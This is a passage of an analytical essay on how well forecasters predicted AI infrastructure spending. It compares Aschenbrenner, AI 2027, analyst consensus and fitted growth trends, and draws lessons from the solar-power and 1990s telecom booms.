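Much of the essay is about whether anything would stop the doubling. Aschenbrenner thought power was the tightest limit, but that American natural gas could supply enough of it. He calculated that a 100-gigawatt cluster would need about $100 billion of power plants and about 1,200 new gas wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year. He thought generators and turbines would be harder to get than gas. For chips, he expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to run short before TSMC's factory capacity did.

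The record on power has mostly supported Aschenbrenner. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach cites Meta's order for ten gas plants to supply a planned 7.5-gigawatt site in Louisiana, and more than 250 gigawatts of new gas capacity in the US pipeline. The pipeline shows that data-center owners turned to gas, the fuel he named, despite their climate pledges, though the projects in it are not yet finished.

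AI revenue grew more slowly than he expected. OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled in six months to $2 billion by February 2024, and he extended that trend to suggest that a large technology company could be earning AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. Few large technology companies publish their AI revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion at an annual rate, which is remarkable growth but still short of his milestone. Companies spent more than he predicted while earning less from AI than his account seemed to require, probably because they were competing with each other and capacity was short.

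Although the forecast was too low for 2026, it could easily be too high for 2030, because the later rows of the table are much harder to meet. Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, investment would have to grow by 41% a year to reach $2 trillion in 2028, then double in each of the next two years to reach $8 trillion. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has forecast "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029," in a passage quoted by Wachter and Wachter, which is consistent with the 2028 row. The 2030 row is more than double Dell'Oro's current forecast for all data centers. By Aschenbrenner's comparison, $1 trillion is about 3% of US economic output, so $8 trillion would be about a quarter.

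Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, judged eight of the technology and infrastructure predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay confirmed by May 2026 and eight of its political and economic predictions false. The tally is somewhat generous because it counts AMD's $1 trillion market forecast for 2030 as a confirmation, when that forecast is evidence that a chip maker agreed with Aschenbrenner, not that anyone had spent the money. Dubach more usefully argues that forecasting with one detailed, dated story works well for regular trends, such as total capex, but badly for elections and other outcomes that depend on political coalitions.

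### AI 2027 and the AI Digest survey

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might progress to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by the end of 2027. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It gave each numerical prediction a multiplier, where 1 means that events moved at the scenario's pace and 0.5 means half as fast.

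Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Growth in computing power, which depends most directly on capital spending, was mostly on pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October.

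The overall result depends heavily on how the graders averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred to average within each subject first, because they were less sure what a given amount of computing power would achieve than how much there would be. That method gives 58% to 66%. The compute results are a better guide to spending than the overall 65%.

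In a later reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the graders wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuation had caught up with it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 also exceeded the $55 billion annual rate that the scenario projected for its leading company in 2026.

The AI Digest survey covered a larger group of 421 people, who forecast AI progress for 2025 around the start of that year, according to Epoch AI. Most had some experience in the field, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were accurate on several tests of AI ability. For example, they predicted a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual best score was 40.7%.

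The forecasters were much less accurate about revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, 90% higher.

Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 number for OpenAI, but the year-end total for OpenAI and Anthropic was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents who explained their forecasts expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still much too low because revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years forecast slower revenue growth than the companies achieved.

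### Who forecast spending better

The table puts the main forecasts side by side. Errors appear only where the target year has arrived or is nearly over.

| Forecaster and date | Method | Quantity | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, December 2023 | Customers' plans and orders | $400 billion of accelerators in 2027 | Probably too low |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Annual doubling from a 2024 estimate | $500 billion of AI investment in 2026 | +53% to +100%, provisional |
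| Epoch AI, on the AI Digest survey, about January 2025 | Median of 421 forecasters | $16 billion of revenue at three laboratories at the end of 2025 | +90% |
| Dell'Oro Group, February 2025 | Spending by customer group | More than $1 trillion of data-center capex in 2029 | Expected three years early |
| McKinsey, April 2025 | Capacity needed, multiplied by its cost | $5.2 trillion for AI by 2030 | Probably too low |
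| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Detailed scenario | $18 billion of revenue at the leading laboratory at the end of 2025 | +11% |
| Nvidia, August 2025 | Customers' plans and orders | $3 trillion to $4 trillion by the end of the decade | Not yet known |
| S&P Global, May 2026 | Suppliers' sales | $1.2 trillion of AI infrastructure sales in 2030 | Not yet known |

AI investment grew much faster than total data-center spending and was therefore harder to forecast, so these percentages don't show which forecaster was most accurate. Two forecasts from the summer of 2024 allow a fairer comparison. In August 2024, Dell'Oro Group estimated that AI could generate more than $1 trillion of infrastructure spending over five years. Aschenbrenner's table implies about $3.9 trillion for 2024 to 2028, nearly four times as much, if its missing years are filled in at steady growth.

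Aschenbrenner's forecast was much closer. 451 Research's count of $337 billion in AI infrastructure sales for 2025 and Goldman's lower estimate for 2026 already total $1.1 trillion. Dell'Oro did say "more than" $1 trillion, and it may have counted fewer kinds of spending, but neither seems enough to explain the difference.

It is less clear that Aschenbrenner's beliefs about AI were the reason. AMD had published a similar forecast six months earlier without predicting machines that could replace researchers. AMD and Aschenbrenner both assumed that very fast growth would continue for several more years, while Dell'Oro and 451 Research assumed that it would soon slow.

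The AI Digest survey is also evidence against a simple link between those beliefs and accuracy. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found no significant difference in how well they forecast the AI benchmarks. Aschenbrenner is a single forecaster, and people probably remember his essay partly because its spending forecast did well. A fair test would cover everyone who made bold claims about AI investment in 2024, including those whose forecasts nobody has checked.

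### What accurate spending forecasts say about AI progress

Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project care about spending mainly because they think it will help produce extremely capable AI. A correct spending forecast supports that view only if the spending would have been less likely had the view been false.

For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will soon do the work of researchers. Suppose also that heavy spending in 2026 was 60% likely if AI will soon do that work and 30% likely if it won't. Seeing the spending should then raise the person's estimate from 20% to 33%. But companies might also spend heavily because they fear their competitors or because memory has become expensive. If those causes raise the 30% figure to 50%, the estimate should rise only to 23%.

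Wachter and Wachter, two finance researchers, use investment data to infer how much AI will contribute to economic growth, on the principle that people's choices reveal what they expect. By that principle, spending is good evidence of what the people who approve it believe. Their beliefs deserve some weight because they know more about their own models than outsiders do, but they could all be wrong together.

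Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI ability depends on computing power growing about threefold a year, as well as on more efficient methods and better ways of using the models. If companies had refused to pay for the computers, both this forecast and his spending forecast would have failed. Companies did pay, but that doesn't show whether the rest of his argument is right.

In the grading of *AI 2027*, total computing power was mostly on pace by early 2026, but the AI Futures Project estimated that no company had conducted a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It was very unsure of this estimate because laboratories reveal little about training. Scores on a standard programming test and AI's boost to AI research were also behind the scenario's forecasts.

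In April 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, in which one of its forecasters moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. By mid-2026, the group had shortened its forecasts slightly again.

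## Forecasts from fitted growth trends

A forecaster can also ignore company guidance and assume that spending will keep growing at its recent rate. Epoch AI measured that rate for the five companies, and extending that trend in early 2026 gave $770 billion of capex for the year. Actual spending will probably exceed that by 3% to 8%, a much smaller error than that of the Wall Street consensus. Similar extrapolations failed badly in 2023 and 2024, and their success in 2025 and 2026 depended on which years the forecaster used to measure growth.

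### How the fit works

Spending that grows by the same percentage every quarter curves upward on an ordinary chart, because each increase is larger than the one before. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line. If C is spending in a quarter and t counts the quarters, constant growth means that

ln C = a + b × t

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a sets the starting level and b is the growth per quarter. The forecaster chooses the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the logged data. Over four quarters spending grows by a factor of e^(4b), so the yearly growth rate is e^(4b) − 1.

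Epoch AI fitted such a line to combined spending over the 11 quarters from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. It found growth of 72% a year, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%. At that rate, b is about 0.136, and spending grows 14.5% a quarter and doubles about every 15 months. A later Epoch AI fit, which left out finance leases and added the first quarter of 2026, still gave about 70% a year.

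The fitted line reaches $155.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At 14.5% growth a quarter, the next three quarters come to about $178 billion, $203 billion and $233 billion, for a 2026 total of about $770 billion. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* noted that companies and analysts expected slower growth.

The 90% interval applies to the growth rate, not the 2026 total. Changing the growth rate pivots the fitted line around the middle of its data, the third quarter of 2024, so growth of 66% would lower the 2026 total to about $720 billion and growth of 78% would raise it to about $820 billion.

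Individual quarters also scatter around the line. If Epoch AI used the standard formula, the width of its interval implies that quarters typically fall about 5% above or below the line, and that any one quarter of 2026 has a 90% chance of falling within about 12% of it. That range is probably too narrow, because it assumes that the growth rate stays constant and that a quarter above the line is no more likely than any other to be followed by another one above it.

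### Testing the trend on 2026 spending

The five companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so the trend forecast had an error of +0.6%. Spending typically differs from the trend by 5%, so such a close match was partly luck. The previous quarter's $140.6 billion was about 4% above the trend, so adding 14.5% to it would have given a forecast of $161 billion, 3% too high.

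Company reports allow a rough test of the trend over the next two quarters. In the second quarter, Amazon (2026) paid $54.2 billion for property and equipment and added $0.6 billion of finance leases. Microsoft paid $35.8 billion and added $5.6 billion of leases, Alphabet spent $44.9 billion and Meta $31.1 billion, according to Platformonomics. Together the four companies spent about $172 billion, while the trend implied $178 billion for these four and Oracle. Oracle had to spend less than $6 billion for the total to match the trend, and its guidance for the year to May 2026 averaged $12.5 billion a quarter.

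In the third quarter, the four companies other than Oracle spent more than the trend for all five. Microsoft paid $39.4 billion in cash and added $7.4 billion of finance leases, according to AlphaSense. Adding the other three companies' spending from Platformonomics gives a total of about $212 billion, compared with a trend of $203 billion.

The table gives two estimates of Oracle's contribution. The lower figures use Oracle's average quarterly guidance, which rises to $17.5 billion in the year to May 2027. The higher figures assume that the $23 billion first-quarter gap between Epoch AI's five-company total and Platformonomics' four-company total stayed the same.

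| Quarter of 2026 | Trend, billions of dollars | Spending, billions of dollars | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 155 | 156 | +0.6% |
| Second | 178 | About 185–195 | +4% to +10% |
| Third | 203 | About 229–233 | +13% to +15% |

The errors are growing, and the third quarter is at or just beyond the edge of the 12% range. Spending has probably accelerated beyond the fitted rate. If fourth-quarter spending matches what the companies' guidance implies, the year would total about $790 billion to $830 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a figure of up to $828 billion for five technology companies, which would put the error at about +8%.

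Higher component prices may explain much of the excess. Subtracting the $45 billion that Amazon and Microsoft attributed to them would leave a total of roughly $750 billion to $790 billion, a range that includes the projection. The adjusted total is not quite comparable with the trend, because equipment prices also changed during the years Epoch AI used for the fit. Microsoft's lease change, by contrast, lowers the measured total by about $15 billion in the second half of 2026.

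### Repeating last year's growth

Three quarters are a short test, but annual figures go back further. We can use them to test an even simpler rule, that each year's growth will match the previous year's. In Vanguard's series, spending rose 21%, from $131 billion in 2021 to $159 billion in 2022. Another 21% rise would have brought it to $193 billion in 2023. Actual spending was $154 billion, 20% below that forecast.

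The next table applies the rule to every year the series allows, alongside a damped version that uses half of the previous year's growth. The consensus columns apply the growth that analysts expected at the start of each year to Vanguard's figures. That expected growth was roughly 20% for 2024 and 2025, according to Goldman Sachs, and about 31% for 2026. Dollar amounts are in billions, and the 2026 outcome is an estimate.

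| Year | Spending | Same growth as last year | Error | Half of last year's growth | Error | Consensus | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 159 | 177 | −10% | 154 | +3% | | |
| 2023 | 154 | 193 | −20% | 176 | −12% | | |
| 2024 | 241 | 149 | +62% | 152 | +59% | 185 | +30% |
| 2025 | 416 | 377 | +10% | 309 | +35% | 289 | +44% |
| 2026 | 777 | 718 | +8% | 567 | +37% | 545 | +43% |

Assuming that each year's growth would match the previous year's produced much more accurate forecasts than the analyst consensus in 2025 and 2026. Over the three years with a consensus figure, the average absolute error was 27% for this method and 39% for analysts. Analysts missed by a similar amount on other counts of the consensus. In figures compiled by Reuters, they raised their 2026 estimate from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

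The consensus forecast for 2024 was far more accurate than the rule's. Spending had dipped in 2023, so the rule predicted another small fall, while analysts expected a recovery. Analysts could use information that is missing from past totals, such as what executives said about the coming year. A mechanical rule reflects a change of direction only after a year of it has passed.

Errors can also grow quickly over longer periods. Extending 2024's growth of 56% for two years would have given a forecast of $590 billion for 2026, an error of +32%. Extending the 3% decline of 2023 for two years would have given $144 billion for 2025, when actual spending was nearly three times as much. A two-year projection made after 2022 came within 3% of spending in 2024, but only because growth was lower than projected in 2023 and then unusually high in 2024.

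### Damped trends

A damped trend assumes that growth fades. The forecaster multiplies each year's growth rate by a number between 0 and 1, often written φ, to get the next year's rate. If the latest growth rate is 72% and φ is 0.5, forecast growth is 36% in the first year, 18% in the second and 9% in the third. A φ of 1 keeps the growth rate constant, and a φ of 0 keeps spending flat.

The usual reason for damping a trend is that exceptionally fast growth tends to slow. Damping also limits errors in long-range forecasts, where a small error in the growth rate compounds into a large error in the level.

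Halving the previous year's growth gave a smaller error than repeating it in 2022, 2023 and 2024, but a much larger one in 2025 and 2026. The average error over the five years was 29% with halving, 22% with no damping and 24% with milder damping (φ = 0.8). This ranking depends entirely on 2025 and 2026, and five years are too few to choose a value of φ.

Analysts' forecasts have looked like heavily damped trends, in which growth slows quickly. In July 2026, estimates compiled by FactSet put spending above $690 billion in fiscal 2026, up more than 80%, and above $900 billion in fiscal 2028. If spending were exactly $690 billion and $900 billion in those years, growth after 2026 would average only 14% a year. FactSet also observed that analysts had repeatedly pushed back the year they expected growth to peak.

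### Whether low forecasts justify extrapolation

The best evidence for extending the trend is Epoch AI's first-quarter projection, because Epoch AI made it before the companies reported their results. The forecast errors above are weaker evidence, because anyone who already knows the results can find a line that fits them.

Unfinished buildings and customers' signed contracts are also reasons to expect growth to continue for a while. Demand also appears to be growing faster than supply. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. They cautioned that the two rates are hard to compare directly.

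The choice of starting date is a serious weakness. Epoch AI began its fit at GPT-4's release, a sensible choice unrelated to the shape of the curve. But spending was also near its low point then, and nobody knew in 2023 that rapid growth was about to begin. A line fitted at the end of that year to Vanguard's figures from 2020 onward would have shown growth of 17% a year.

Fitting the trend from 2020 would have given poor forecasts in later years too. It would have projected $271 billion for 2025 and, after a refit with that year's data, $440 billion for 2026, both below the consensus that extrapolation is supposed to improve on. Starting the annual fit in 2023 raises the 2026 projection to $673 billion. A forecaster extending the current trend therefore has to judge when it began, and that judgment can matter more than the method.

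The successes of 2025 and 2026 are also closer to one success than to two as evidence, because both years belong to the same boom, as do the analysts' errors. The 11 quarters in Epoch AI's fit are not independent either, because a large building project raises spending in several consecutive quarters.

Fast-growing series also attract more attention than ordinary ones. If 320 industries each had a one-in-four chance of growing by more than 50% in any year, regardless of the year before, about 20 would do so two years in a row. Analysts would draw trend lines for those 20, but only about five of them would grow that fast in the third year. Hyperscaler spending probably has more momentum than the industries in this example, but people are discussing it partly because it has already grown so much.

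A fitted line can't be used to predict when growth will stop. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month. Twelve more doublings would multiply it by 4,096, so that trend has to slow soon. Growth of 72% a year can last longer, though not indefinitely, and earlier investment booms offer better evidence of how such growth ends. Epoch AI describes its extended trends for capex and cash flow as simple extrapolations, not forecasts that take everything into account.

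Past forecasts were too low, which is a good reason to raise the consensus forecast but a weaker reason to expect any particular growth rate. The recent trend deserves considerable weight in forecasts for the coming year because data centers are already being built and customers are waiting. It deserves less weight for each later year, because today's orders and contracts cover less of that year's spending.

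### From dollars to computing power

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Hyperscaler spending grew about 1.7-fold a year. The ratio suggests that each dollar bought about 45% more computing power every year. This estimate is rough because the chip figure covers the whole world and the spending figure includes buildings and warehouses.

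Better chips account for some of the difference. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom increased its shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, by about 65%, but the computing power it shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

Higher prices, such as the memory costs behind Amazon's increased guidance, have the opposite effect. Companies can also spend money long before they gain computing power, since they pay for much of a building before installing any chips.

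The amount of useful work AI can do may grow even faster than computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for agentic inference (running models on tasks with many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work, presumably because software improved and chips became better suited to it.

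More computing doesn't always produce a more capable model, because a company can use extra chips to serve more customers with the same model or to run experiments that fail, as well as to train a better one. Ability also has no natural unit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162, but that doesn't make Astra 2% more capable. Even the ranking of models depends on the task, since Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but trailed it in software engineering.

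### What a spending trend adds to arguments about AI timelines

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing the work of human researchers. Many arguments for short timelines assume that computing power will keep growing quickly. The spending record supports that assumption for the recent past, since companies were still increasing their purchases in late 2026. It does not help estimate how much computing power a given ability requires.

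Suppose an ability will arrive when the computing power sold each quarter is 100 times today's. If that quarterly total grows 2.5-fold a year, this will take about five years. If spending stops growing and only computing power per dollar improves, by 45% a year, it will take about 12 years. A forecaster who expects the spending trend to continue should therefore expect the ability much sooner than one who thinks spending will level off.

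The amount of computing power the ability requires is much less certain than the growth rate. At growth of 2.5-fold a year, reaching the required amount would take two and a half years if the ability needs 10 times as much computing power, and seven and a half years if it needs 1,000 times as much. Even a perfect forecast of spending would not narrow that range, and better training methods could shorten the time without any increase in spending.

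Anyone who assumes that computing power will grow 2.5-fold a year has already assumed most of the spending needed to buy it, so citing the capex trend as a further reason for a short timeline would count the same growth twice. The trend is more useful as a check on that assumption. If spending fell well below the trend for several quarters, forecasts that depend on rapid growth in computing power would need later dates, unless chips or training methods improved fast enough to compensate.

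## Forecasting records in earlier investment booms

Forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power for about 15 years, until 2026, when installations were on course to fall for the first time in more than a decade. In the US telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, the costliest forecasts were too high. Companies built networks to carry internet traffic, which grew much more slowly than many executives believed.

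### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises its member governments, publishes a World Energy Outlook every year. For years, its main scenario showed annual additions of solar capacity worldwide staying roughly flat or falling, while actual additions kept rising. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey observed in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest data but hardly changed the trend that followed.

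In its 2010 outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 180 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2024. The world passed that total in January 2015, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. The IEA's 2015 outlook projected that yearly additions would stay below their 2013 level until at least 2035. Its 2018 outlook projected that additions would fall to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

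Counts of the solar capacity actually built also differ, partly because some countries report the panels' maximum output and others report the smaller amount that the grid connection can carry. *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026) gives a world total of 2,393 GW for the end of 2025. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026), which converts every country's figure to panel output, gives 2,953 GW. The table shows both counts where they are available.

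| IEA outlook | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW in total in 2024 | Passed in January 2015 |
| 2015 | Yearly additions below the 2013 level until at least 2035 | 634–697 GW added in 2025, more than ten times the 2015 figure |
| 2016 | About 715 GW in total in 2025 | 2,393–2,953 GW |
| 2018 | Additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 634–697 GW added in 2025 |
| 2020 | 1,319 GW in total in 2025 | 2,393–2,953 GW |
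| 2021 | About 1,365 GW in total in 2025 | 2,393–2,953 GW |

Three of these outlooks give a total for 2025, so they show whether the projections improved. Against the lower count, the 2016 outlook has an error of +235%, the 2020 outlook +81% and the 2021 outlook +75%. The later errors are smaller, but those outlooks also had fewer years in which to go wrong. Spreading each error evenly over the years it covers allows for this:

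yearly error = (outcome ÷ projection)^(1 ÷ years ahead) − 1

The yearly errors were 14%, 13% and 15%. After years of public criticism, the agency was still underestimating growth by about as much as before.

Analysts have underestimated AI spending by more than earlier forecasts underestimated solar additions, after accounting for how far ahead each forecast looked. The 2018 outlook expected solar additions of roughly 100 GW a year, which would have been too low for 2025 by 30% for each year ahead. The September 2024 consensus for hyperscaler capex in 2026 was too low by about 54% for each year ahead.

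### Why the projections stayed flat

Koomey thought the agency treated government policy as the main, and perhaps only, cause of growth. Its main scenario assumed that governments would renew their current policies but not strengthen them, so projected solar additions stopped rising. He found this inconsistent, because solar panels are mass-produced and their cost had fallen by 20% to 25% each time cumulative production doubled.

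The flat scenario implied much cheaper panels. If the world has 500 GW of panels and adds 100 GW a year for 20 years, cumulative production rises fivefold, or about 2.3 doublings, which would cut costs by 40% to 49%. Buyers would probably want more panels at that price, but annual purchases in the scenario stayed the same. Koomey also suspected that the agency's model contained fixed limits on how much solar power a grid could take.

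The Energy Watch Group, which campaigns for renewable energy, also blamed old data. By September 2015, market analysts expected the world to add 55 to 60 GW that year, but the outlook published in November did not include this growth.

Fatih Birol, the agency's head, replied that its projections depended on the policies in force when it made them. "If the policies change, the numbers do change as well," he told reporters in 2015. He added that the agency had projected hydropower and wind accurately, and solar too in a separate scenario that assumed strong climate policy. He has also stressed that the outlook's scenarios are not forecasts, according to PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar*.

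The distinction is fair, since a scenario can be useful without being likely. But policy does not appear to be the main reason for the errors, because even the scenarios with ambitious policies were far too low. The 2016 outlook's climate scenario had 814 GW of solar capacity in 2025, only 14% more than the main scenario and about a third of the lower count of actual capacity. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer noted in a column for pv magazine that even the 2022 outlook's scenario for net-zero emissions by 2050 had yearly solar additions peaking at 657 GW in 2040. The world had roughly reached that rate by 2025. Their review of outlooks from 1993 to 2022 found that the agency had mostly projected total energy demand well, so the problem was specific to fast-growing technologies such as solar power.

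The agency has also had to raise the projections that it does call forecasts. Its 2021 forecast of renewable additions for that year was nearly 40% higher than the one it had made a year earlier, according to Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021). The earlier forecast was too low partly because the agency expected the Covid-19 pandemic to do more damage than it did.

Some critics feared that low projections would discourage investment in solar power, though several experts disagreed, according to Axios' *IEA's reports spark a metaphysical debate over the energy future* (2019). If the projections did discourage investment, the effect was too small to make them accurate.

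### How the solar run ended

In October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast of renewable growth to 2030 by 5%, mainly because it expected less solar power, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). It still expected a record of nearly 600 GW of new solar capacity in 2025, and actual additions were 634 GW. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the agency now expects 547 GW in 2026, a drop of 14%.

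Most of the drop is in China, which accounted for more than 60% of the world's additions in 2025. The Chinese government stopped guaranteeing solar producers a fixed payment, so they have to sell their power on the open market for much less. In many countries, solar plants also produce more power at midday than the grid can use, which lowers prices and forces some plants to switch off. Growth ended because solar plants became less profitable to own, even though panels were cheaper than ever.

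The research firm BloombergNEF had predicted in December 2025 that solar installations would fall, but China slowed more than the firm expected, according to *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). Its forecast for 2026 fell from 649 GW in August to 584 GW in October, and then to 556 GW at the end of November in the third cut of the year, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). If the last figure is right, the August forecast was about 17% too high with only about four months of the year left. Wall Street analysts raised their capex estimates in the same gradual way, and forecasters who react slowly will be too low during a boom and too high when it turns.

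Both organizations expect growth to resume in 2027, but only enough to return additions to about their 2025 level by 2030. The IEA's 2025 outlook projects average additions of 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. This is another forecast of roughly flat additions, and it has matched the data so far, after a decade in which additions grew more than tenfold.

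Spending on solar power peaked before installations did. In 2025, investment fell 11.5% to $436 billion while the capacity added rose 15%, according to Jäger-Waldau, so each gigawatt cost about 23% less. He attributes the drop in investment to large power plants, since spending on small systems grew. Manufacturers had also overbuilt, and by the end of 2025 their factories could make 1,635 GW of panels a year, more than twice what the world installed, although some production lines were too old to compete.

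### The telecommunications boom

US telecommunications companies increased their capital spending rapidly after 1996, when Congress opened their markets to more competition. Spending peaked in 2000 and fell by roughly half by 2003. Much of the money went into fiber-optic networks. A common justification was that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year.

A US Department of Commerce paper from April 1998 attributed the claim to UUNET, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked at AT&T Labs during the boom, traced the claim to that paper in a 2010 message to the network operators' mailing list NANOG. In *historical query concerning the Internet bubble* (2010), he added that UUNET's executives had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network. Other people repeated the figure as a measure of traffic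 on the whole internet.

Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman had measured traffic and published much lower figures in 1998. Odlyzko reported in *Internet growth* that traffic on the main US long-distance links had roughly doubled every year since early 1997. It had doubled every three or four months only for a short period in 1995 and 1996.

He also used simple arithmetic to show that the popular claim that traffic was doubling every three months was impossible. At the end of 1994 the main network carried about 15 terabytes a month. Doubling every three months would have multiplied that by 16 each year, or by nearly 17 million over six years. Divided among 500 million users, the resulting traffic would have averaged 1.5 megabits per second per user, day and night. Most users had modems limited to 28 kilobits per second and were online for less than an hour a day. Actual traffic at the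 end of 2000 was roughly 1,300 to 2,300 times the 1994 level.

The inflated figure was still in use just before spending fell. When Level 3, which was building a national fiber network, presented its third-quarter 2000 results, its chief executive, James Crowe, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He said this proved that fiber supply could not meet demand within the next few years. A company planning two years ahead on the three-month figure would have expected traffic to grow 256-fold, compared with fourfold if traffic doubled annually.

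Better estimates were available from the consulting firm RHK, which put traffic growth at about 200% a year, and from a joint study by J.P. Morgan and McKinsey, which put it close to 100%. Investors could have used them to check whether the network was being overbuilt, but many of the people quoting a higher figure than either of these were selling capacity or shares.

Traffic kept growing quickly, but capacity grew faster. On the link between the United States and SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, traffic grew by 88% a year from May 1996 to February 2001 while capacity grew by 165%. At those rates, the share of the link in use would have fallen by about four fifths. Odlyzko considered this typical. When SWITCH tripled the link's capacity in late 1998, traffic rose only briefly above its usual trend, so the extra capacity created little extra demand.

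The telecommunications case is a reason for caution about arguments based on shortage. Epoch AI's estimate that demand for AI output is growing faster than capacity takes the same form as Crowe's argument, but the evidence for it is better because prices in the two booms moved in opposite directions. Transmission prices were falling fast by 2001, whereas in 2026 Anthropic paid much more for short-term computing capacity than under its long contracts. If the price of renting AI chips kept falling by more than better chips would explain, that would be an early sign that supply had overtaken demand.

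### Size compared with the economy

In December 2025, Goldman Sachs put recent AI capital spending at 0.8% of GDP, compared with peaks of 1.5% or more in other technology booms of the past 150 years. It calculated that hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the telecommunications peak. The comparison starts too late to include Britain's railway boom of the 1840s.

Spending passed that threshold within months. By the second quarter of 2026, the five largest hyperscalers were spending at an annual rate of about $740 billion to $780 billion, and the mid-2026 consensus for the full year was $755 billion, 8% above the telecommunications peak. Goldman Sachs's later estimate of AI investment inside the United States, $581 billion, is about 1.7% of US output, assuming $1 trillion is about 3%. That estimate includes more companies than the hyperscalers, so it is not a direct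 update of the 0.8% figure.

Goldman Sachs used the earlier booms to argue that spending still had room to grow. That argument was right about 2026, but now that spending has passed the telecommunications peak, the comparison gives little reason to expect more growth. It also doesn't show that spending is about to fall, because no particular share of GDP is a limit on investment.

Dividing hyperscalers' worldwide spending by US GDP makes the boom look larger than it is, because they build all over the world. Most estimates put only about half of data-center capacity in the United States, according to Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. The United States also imports much of the hardware, so the spending adds less to its GDP than the totals suggest. Even so, Carpinelli and colleagues found that US investment in information-processing equipment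 and software grew at an annual rate of 36% in the first quarter of 2025, faster in nominal terms than in any quarter since IBM launched its personal computer in the 1980s.

### Four phases of a spending cycle

S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) divides spending cycles into four phases: build, stretch, overshoot and digest. In the build phase, companies invest more because they expect good returns on new capital. In the stretch phase, they keep investing even as borrowing becomes more expensive. Overshoot begins when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. In the digest phase, companies cut spending while they absorb what they have built.

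The telecommunications boom fits this description well. Solar power fits less well because its turning point came from a change in Chinese policy that lowered returns, not from more expensive financing.

The phases are hard to use for forecasting, because nobody can observe the return on the next data center until years after a company has paid for it. S&P Global instead tracks the ratio of capex to depreciation, which has risen above its dot-com-era peak. A high ratio mostly shows that spending has grown quickly. If a company's assets last six years and its spending is flat, the ratio is 1. If spending grows by 72% a year, as hyperscaler capex did from 2023 to 2025, the ratio is about 2.6, whether the investments are good or bad. The ratio also shows how much depreciation is still to come. If spending stopped growing, depreciation would keep rising for about five years.

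Share prices are not a much better guide to timing. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, cite evidence that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but does not necessarily lower average returns. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry, such as application companies with thin profits and speculative data-center projects.

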